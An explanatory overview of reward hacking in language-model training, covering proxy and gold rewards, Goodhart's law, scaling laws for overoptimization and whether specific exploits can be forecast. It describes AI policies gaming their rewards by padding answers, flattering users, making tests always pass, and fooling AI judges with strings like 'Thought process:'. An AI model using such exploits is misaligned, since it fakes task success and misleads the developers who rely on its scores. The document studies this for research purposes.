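# Predicting how much an AI will exploit its reward, and predicting which exploits it will find

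## Proxy rewards, overoptimization and what a forecast can be about

Developers train language models partly by having a scoring program rate their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. The score never matches exactly what the developers want, so a model trained hard enough on it tends to find ways of scoring well that help nobody. It may pad its answers, flatter the user, or tamper with the tests meant to check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. Before starting a training run, a developer would like to know how much reward hacking to expect and what form it will take, but answering one of these questions may not answer the other.

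### Training against a reward model

The best-known scheme of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their choices. Finally, an optimization algorithm changes the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses.

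The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The annotators never supply that number. They only say which of two answers is better, and a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects their choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If A scores 1 point higher than B, annotators should pick A about 73% of the time. If A scores 2 points higher, they should pick it about 88% of the time. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

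Any feature that correlates with annotators' choices can influence a reward model's score, and length is the standard example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, including WebGPT, which has about 19,600 human-judged examples of long-form question answering. Always picking the longer answer would match the WebGPT annotators' choices only 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet when the trained reward model scored eight answers to the same question, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. It gave the two answers in most comparisons nearly equal scores, and where the scores differed clearly, rightly or wrongly, the difference mostly followed length.

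A developer can use such a reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

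Both methods move the policy's output away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and its starting point π₀, the divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a tenth of the starting policy's responses are longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the optimized policy produces only those responses, in the same relative proportions. Each is then ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

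In reinforcement learning, developers often keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence times a constant. When Singhal and colleagues tripled that constant, the average WebGPT answer after training was 120 tokens long instead of 230, but the reward was also lower. For best-of-n, researchers usually compute the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. This formula can overstate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example equivalent to choosing between two equally likely responses, where the actual divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets.

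### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploits

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximizes. It can come from human comparisons, AI judges, or programs such as unit tests and math checkers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys training against all three and finds that each has the weakness of reducing a complicated aim to a simple signal.

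The gold reward is the score that represents what the developers want. Researchers use it for measurement and keep it out of training. In experiments it is also a stand-in, but a better one than the proxy used for training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests and measured them with the complete set. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate reached 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

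Overoptimization is the regime in which raising the proxy reward further leaves the gold reward unchanged or lowers it. Aouad and colleagues use the word only when the gold reward falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, where more optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. The coding runs eventually showed the strong form.

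An exploit is a particular behavior that earns proxy reward without doing what the developers wanted. In the coding runs, one exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison in the proxy tests came out true. In the WebGPT case, the exploit was writing longer answers, and the average length grew from 100 tokens to 230 after reinforcement learning. To measure how much this contributed to the gain in reward, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers within each bin before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained, and the rest came from the shift toward longer answers. On their other two datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained, so length explained less of it there.

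A policy can rely on an exploit well before overoptimization begins. People often prefer a fuller answer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes, so some of the added length may be worthwhile. Simulated annotators preferred the trained WebGPT policy to its starting point in 58% of comparisons. The figure was 56% for a policy that Singhal and colleagues had rewarded only for coming close to a target length. The simulated annotators may themselves favor length, which is one reason the choice of gold reward matters.

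The exploit can also change when developers change the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models grade-school math problems, each with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong one. An older model favored padding, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, overcorrected and scored padded correct answers below short correct ones, and sometimes below short wrong ones. A policy trained against one of these newer models would be rewarded for shorter answers.

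### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from economics. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

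*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, all of which can arise when a reward favors long answers. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error. If the score is quality plus noise, the top-scoring answer probably got a few points for its length that its quality did not justify. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose longer answers were better among the 100- to 300-token answers that annotators compared, but training then moves on to 1,000 tokens. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a symptom of quality instead of a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words to an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with goals of its own, such as a policy that has learned that its judge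 rewards length and buries a wrong answer in text to get it accepted.

Some of these mechanisms are easier to predict than others. The effect of regressional Goodhart can be calculated in simple cases. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer scoring 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. Harder selection therefore keeps improving quality, at half the rate the score rises. So when a gold score turns around and falls, something besides this simple kind of noise must be the cause. The usual explanation is extremal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that much depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and that optimizing the proxy can damage the goal when very large errors are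 not rare enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought their models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that their trends might break once models became capable of it.

### Four things to forecast

Before starting the run, the developer whose reward model overrates long answers could forecast the amount of overoptimization. She could predict the gold reward after a given number of nats of optimization, or the gap between proxy and gold reward at that point. Her forecast would be a number or a curve, and it could be exactly right even if she never learned that the answers got longer.

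She could instead forecast the onset, the training step at which exploitation passes a threshold. The threshold has to be explicit, or two people will date the onset of the same run differently. Beigi and colleagues track the overall rate of hacks, meaning programs that score high on the proxy tests and low on the gold ones. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) train a small model on math problems, with AI judges supplying the reward, and track each pattern of cheating separately. For each pattern, they measure the share of outputs that show it, are wrong, and still get past the judge. Onset is the point at which that share has been at least 5 percentage points above its starting level for two evaluations in a row.

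Forecasts of amount and of overall onset are aggregate forecasts. They predict a total, an average or a rate, and do not say which exploits make it up. (An onset date for one named pattern, as in Lyu and colleagues' work, says more than that, since it is a claim about the exploit as well as the date.)

An exploit forecast is a prediction of which behavior will appear. The tractable version starts from a list of exploits and predicts which one will appear, or which will appear first. Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 families of answers known to fool judges, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare assertion in French that the answer is correct. Every entry on such a list needs a detector, or the forecast can't be scored. The developer might list padding, flattery and invented citations, and predict that padding will come first. She could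 be wrong because a different entry comes first or because the policy finds an exploit that isn't on the list. Lyu and colleagues caution that policies larger than theirs may find such unlisted exploits.

The remaining case is an exploit that is on no list. Nobody can forecast it by name, since naming it would put it on the list. A forecaster can only give a probability, such as a 10% chance that the next run will turn up an exploit that no existing detector covers. Checking that number takes a long series of runs, because a single run cannot show it to be wrong. Unlisted exploits are possible even in well-studied systems. In the same five reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings, Fein and colleagues found two biases that they believe nobody had described before. One depends on the position of an answer, and the other on how closely a text resembles the style of particular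 language models.

Scaling studies, which fit curves of reward against amount of optimization, show at most that the total amount of exploitation is predictable. They don't show that the particular exploits are unpredictable, because they measure scores and do not catalogue exploits. A smooth curve could result from exploits that any competent engineer would have listed beforehand or from exploits that would have surprised everyone. Aouad and colleagues, for example, fit gold reward as a function of nats and of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues did see optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, but they report this only in a footnote about other experiments.

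The claim that exploits are unforeseeable needs its own evidence. Anecdotes of surprise are weak evidence because they show only that nobody predicted the behavior, not that nobody could have. To test the claim properly, someone has to write down a prediction before training, as Lyu and colleagues did for some of their runs, and then search the outputs for anything the prediction missed.

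## How to forecast the amount of overoptimization

To forecast the amount of overoptimization, researchers predict the gold reward from how hard the developer optimizes the proxy. Most of this work follows a procedure that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. They measured the gold reward under light optimization, fitted a curve to the measurements, and used it to predict the gold reward under heavier optimization.

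### Building the curve

Fitting a curve takes many measurements, and paying people to judge that many responses would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the gold reward. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family that they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

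They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts from the policy and marked the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score at many points, using it only to measure the results.

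Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1.25 then means that the average response has improved by 1.25 standard deviations. On the horizontal axis they put d = √KL, the square root of the divergence in nats, because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

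Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score. The coefficient α determines how fast it rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying candidates on their data rather than deriving them from theory. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small d. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would make the slope finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse.

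For best-of-n, the coefficients α and β both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of all sizes, and β fell as the proxy grew. A developer could therefore fit curves for a few small proxies, extend the trend in the coefficients, and forecast the curve for a larger proxy before training it.

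### Where the peak is

The most useful number on the curve is the point where the gold score stops rising. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β exp(α/β − 1).

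As a made-up example, suppose a developer has fitted a best-of-n curve and found α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. She solves log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 to find the number of samples and gets n ≈ 1,400. The gold score there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.5) = 1.25.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
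| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Keeping the best of 100 responses achieves 94% of the peak score, and keeping the best of 60,000 still achieves 93%. Missing the peak therefore does little harm to the developer's product, but the flatness makes the peak hard to forecast. If she underestimates β as 0.15, she will place the peak at 11.1 nats and draw about 180,000 responses per prompt when 1,400 would do. She will expect a gold score of 1.67 and get 1.11.

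The peak is even more sensitive in reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 (also invented), the peak is at 20 nats. Lowering β to 0.36 moves it to 35 nats.

### Testing the forecast

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and compared the new measurements with the curve. They report that the formula predicted accurately, but they show the match as a plot and give no figure for the error. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted the curve at low divergences and checked it at higher ones, but that test is weaker because they had already seen the full range of data when they chose the formula.

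The extrapolation from 1,000 samples to 60,000 was fairly short in terms of d, the variable that the law uses. Although the number of samples grew 60-fold, d rose by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

The forecast also depended little on the size of the policy. When Gao and colleagues used a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, it started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. Since they tried only two sizes, a trend could still appear over a wider range.

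### Where the laws fell short

Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy score. It looked almost linear in d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and the formulas they tried gave forecasts that were too low at high divergences. A developer can still estimate the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because she can read the proxy score off her own run and only has to forecast the gold score. But she can't do this before the run starts.

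With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons in their training data, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

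A third problem is that divergence isn't comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also started to fall at a much higher divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the one before, and without a penalty on divergence, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

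The laws describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold score of all, 0.55. The proxy score rose throughout.

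Many developers also collect fresh comparisons partway through training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case by assuming that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and that α and β stay the same. The final gold score is then d(α − β log d + β log k), so splitting the same distance into k rounds raises the score by βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small policy and found broadly this pattern. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. However, the reward models also became more robust over the rounds, which conflicts with the assumption that the coefficients stay constant. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked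 far better than the alternatives, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every design.

The whole approach has two further limits. The gold model is only a model, so the experiments leave out any mismatch between its scores and what people want. The policies were also too weak for adversarial Goodhart, so the laws may break down once models can manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought this might come with abrupt changes in behavior. A good fit to past runs can't rule this out, because those runs contain no examples of such manipulation.

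### The same shape in other kinds of training

The gold score has also risen and then fallen in many other settings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human judges preferred the optimized summaries at first. Further optimization made the summaries worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the judges' preferences.

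In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the main trends with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n, though, they had trouble seeing any overoptimization up to n = 12,500 until they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning where the reward comes from rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

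Training without a separate reward model is a harder test of the laws. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy then contains an implicit reward for each response y, equal to a constant times log π(y) − log π₀(y). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven limits on the divergence. Their gold reward was the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

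This win rate also rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose limits, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore support √KL as the axis but don't show which formula is right. The two formulas give similar predictions within the measured range, but beyond it the quadratic in d eventually falls much faster.

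Policy size mattered more with DPO than it had for Gao and colleagues. The policy with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This is likely because the policy and the reward model are the same network in DPO, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a dataset contains only two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A policy that answers A half the time and B half the time minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always answers C, which appears nowhere in the data.

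### How many comparisons support how much optimization

Gao and colleagues left open how the forecast should depend on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of log M and K.

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The developer then sees the results of M comparisons and may change the policy by up to K nats. Her average gain is at most

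σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives the two limits separately. For the divergence, it uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old policy. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the old policy, R follows the normal distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

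The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are suitable on average. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains her nothing on average. She can't do better than picking the best suitable response among those compared. Let Z be its advantage over μ, or zero if no such response beats μ. Since the maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum, the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). The average of Z is at most the logarithm of this bound, divided by t. Choosing the best t as before gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

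Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, so a better proof could not lower it by much. The √K part agrees with the early rise in the best-of-n law, where the gold score is close to αd. The log M part is new, and it suggests that more data would do little to fix overoptimization. If every response is suitable (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

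The result also suggests that a developer should let K grow in step with log(pM), so that ten times as many comparisons justify up to 2.3 more nats. It doesn't give a starting value for K, because p is a stylized measure of how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another, and Aouad and colleagues do not estimate it. The bound limits how high the gold reward can peak but doesn't predict how fast it falls afterward.

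To test the law, they trained proxies of three sizes on preferences from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. The full dataset had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n with the highest average gold reward, and recorded the gain at that n.

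They then fitted a + b√(log M) to the peak gains of ten proxies in each setting, and tried alternatives that used log M, √M or M. Some settings used best-of-n, and others used exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. Some settings also had noisy labels, with about a third of the preferences differing from the gold model's ranking.

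The proposed law had an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 in the settings without noise and 0.947 to 0.963 in those with it. The curves in M and √M fitted much worse, with R² no higher than 0.571 and 0.803 respectively. The curve in log M fitted almost as well as the proposed law, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels (0.954 to 0.951 with best-of-n and 0.949 to 0.947 with tilting). Statistical tests favored the proposed law for the two larger proxies without noise, but could not distinguish between the two curves in any setting with the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

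This near tie is unsurprising, because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over the range they tested. If both curves passed through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number to 30 million would add a further 59% of the improvement between those points under √(log M), and 74% under log M. A developer planning her annotation budget could tolerate that uncertainty. The experiment mainly rules out gains proportional to the number of comparisons, or even to its square root.

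All of these fits describe data that Aouad and colleagues had already collected, so they include no test like the 60,000-sample one. Gold rewards for individual prompts were not quite normally distributed, which suggests that the law doesn't depend closely on the assumption of normality. The larger gaps are that no people supplied preferences and that no policy was trained, since best-of-n and tilting both select from responses that the starting policy wrote. Aouad and colleagues leave both to future work.

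### Choosing a yardstick, a range and a holdout

A developer using these methods first has to decide how to measure optimization. Within a single optimization method, √KL has the best record. She should fit best-of-n and reinforcement learning separately, because their KL scales are so different. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n ended at 8.4 nats, while some reinforcement learning runs went past 150. If she has to compare the two, the proxy score is a better measure than √KL.

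For best-of-n, the forecaster also has to check that the usual formula for the divergence applies. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* explains that the formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is usually true of long answers but often not of short ones. If the highest-scoring response has a 1% chance of being drawn in each sample, the true divergence cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 nats at n = 10,000.

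It is harder to decide how far to extrapolate. Long extrapolations save computation, since each additional nat of best-of-n takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. But the best-of-n law can't hold indefinitely if the gold reward has a lowest value, because the gold reward it predicts falls without limit as d grows.

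Small samples also contain little information about rare responses with very high proxy scores. The average gold reward under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows, which contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that it does so at most once. For example, suppose responses are good (gold reward 1) in the bottom 37% of proxy scores, bad (0) from there to the 99th percentile, good up to the 99.99th, and bad above that. The average gold reward is then 0.38 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000. A developer who stopped measuring at n = 1,000 would have no warning of the later fall.

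Reinforcement learning also makes forecasting harder because it changes the policy that the developer measured. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to value features such as headers and lists more or less than before, and forecast how each edit would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. They sampled responses from the current policy and predicted that the gap would widen if the responses with the largest gaps also gained the most reward from the edit. They fixed every forecast before training, then tested it.

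Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of six edits almost matched the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who had trusted the early result would have chosen badly. Wang and colleagues excluded two other edits from these figures because they made responses grow uncontrollably long, following a rule set beforehand. The forecasts did better for three ordinary upgrades, which replaced the reward model with one trained on more data or built on a different base model. These upgrades kept their predicted order through step 200.

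In a later analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the reversal was associated with how far each policy had moved from its starting point. They recommend tracking this divergence during training and repeating the calculation at a checkpoint. Similar caution with the curves of Gao and colleagues would mean extrapolating only a short distance at a time. For example, a developer who has measured up to d = 2.4 has a precedent for forecasting to d = 3.2, but not to d = 10.

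A reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons is easy to measure, but it may not reliably predict overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. But Coste and colleagues found that, among five reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy.

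So the developer needs gold scores for responses selected with the proxy or produced by a model trained on it. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n also needs gold scores, since it uses samples scored by both the proxy and the gold measure. She should also fit her curve without the most heavily optimized part of her data and check whether the curve predicts that part, as Gao and colleagues did with everything beyond n = 1,000. If she uses gold scores to choose where to stop, she needs a separate set of prompts to estimate the result, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Some of those prompts should differ in kind from the training prompts, since overoptimization did the most damage on such prompts in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments.

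## Why a smooth curve does not reveal which exploits produce it

The set of exploits can change from run to run while the curve stays the same. So even if one of these curves has predicted the gold reward in several runs, a developer can't rely on it to predict which exploits will appear in the next one.

### A thousand possible exploits

If a training environment has 1,000 possible exploits and each run has a 5% chance of finding any particular one, independently of the others, then a run finds 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Roughly two thirds of runs find between 43 and 57, so the developer can forecast the number of exploits well.

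But she can't forecast which exploits a run will find. Two runs both find a given exploit with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so on average they share only 2.5 exploits. If she used the 50 exploits from one run as her forecast for the next, she would typically get two or three right.

Suppose instead that ten of the exploits are easy to find, so that a run has a 90% chance of finding each, and that the chance for each of the other 990 is about 4.1%. A run still finds about 50 exploits, 9 of them easy, and the standard deviation of that total is still between 6 and 7. But two runs now share about 10 exploits, 8 of them easy. A developer who predicts the ten easy exploits will get 9 right on average, compared with 0.5 for any list of ten when every exploit had a probability of 5%.

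The average number of exploits a run finds is the sum of their probabilities, and the average number that two runs share is the sum of the squares of those probabilities. For a given total, the overlap is smallest when all exploits are equally likely, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few of them. At the extreme, 50 exploits are certain to be found, the other 950 are never found, and every run finds the same 50. The more concentrated the probability is, the easier the exploits are to foresee. Even with ten easy exploits, 41 of the 50 in a typical run are unlikely ones, so a developer who always predicts the familiar exploits would still miss most of what her runs find.

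She has to compare lists of exploits from different runs to learn how concentrated the probabilities are. She would learn more about this from two detailed lists than from a hundred totals.

The total is predictable here because the exploits are independent and numerous. If something in the training setup raised every exploit's chance to 8% in half of all runs and lowered it to 2% in the rest, the average would still be 50, but the totals would cluster around 80 and 20. The total is also hard to predict if one exploit causes most of the damage and no other would take its place, because the developer then has to know whether that exploit will appear. Beigi and colleagues saw something like this substitution when they blocked two of three families of exploits in their coding environment, and hacking concentrated on whichever family still earned reward.

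The information bound of Aouad and colleagues, which treats gold rewards as independent normal draws, also does not show which exploits produce the curve. The best of 1,000 such draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, usually within 0.4 of that, but each of the 1,000 responses is equally likely to be the best.

### How a mixture becomes a power law

A smooth curve can also come from mixing exploits that differ greatly in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics for a different problem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Other researchers had found that when language models made k attempts at each task in a collection, the share of tasks still unsolved fell roughly as a power law, k^(−b), once most tasks had been solved. This was puzzling because the chance of failing a single task k times falls exponentially, as (1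 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline for individual tasks, using 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse.

The same calculation works for exploits and runs. If each run finds an exploit with probability p, the chance that k runs all miss it is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. Suppose that the density of exploits with discovery probability p is close to C p^(b−1) when p is near zero, for some constants C and b. For large k, the average share of exploits still undiscovered is then

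∫ e^(−pk) C p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant that depends only on b. Runs find the easy exploits early, so the ones that remain are increasingly the rare ones, and the average falls more and more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law can appear only if the probabilities have this shape near zero.

For example, if the 1,000 exploits had probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 10%, instead of 5% each, a run would still find 50 on average. The table shows how many exploits remain unfound after k runs.

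| Runs | All exploits at 5% | Spread from 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 599 | 624 |
| 100 | 6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

After ten runs the two cases look nearly the same. After a hundred, the spread-out case has about 16 times as many undiscovered exploits, and their number is close to 10,000/k. The developer could forecast about one new exploit in run 101. She could use the exponent to estimate how many rare exploits to expect, but not to identify them.

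Power laws do not always appear. With repeated attempts, Meta's Llama 3 8B model complied with every one of the harmful requests within the sampling budget. With no very hard requests to slow the average, the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common in benchmarks partly because designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty. Nobody selects exploits that way, so their probabilities may be distributed differently. The calculation also assumes that every run repeats the same setup, which stops being true once the developer starts fixing the exploits she finds.

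### Sudden changes

When a single exploit dominates, total exploitation can jump. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small reinforcement learning agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. As they made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply at a particular network size.

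In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that were supposed to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so highway traffic kept moving quickly while the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress. The smaller agents' behavior would not have led an observer to expect this. Pan and colleagues concluded that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough to ensure the safety of ML systems."

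The Atari game shows the opposite problem. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally earned more of both rewards, so the totals showed no sign of reward hacking. But some agents had found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

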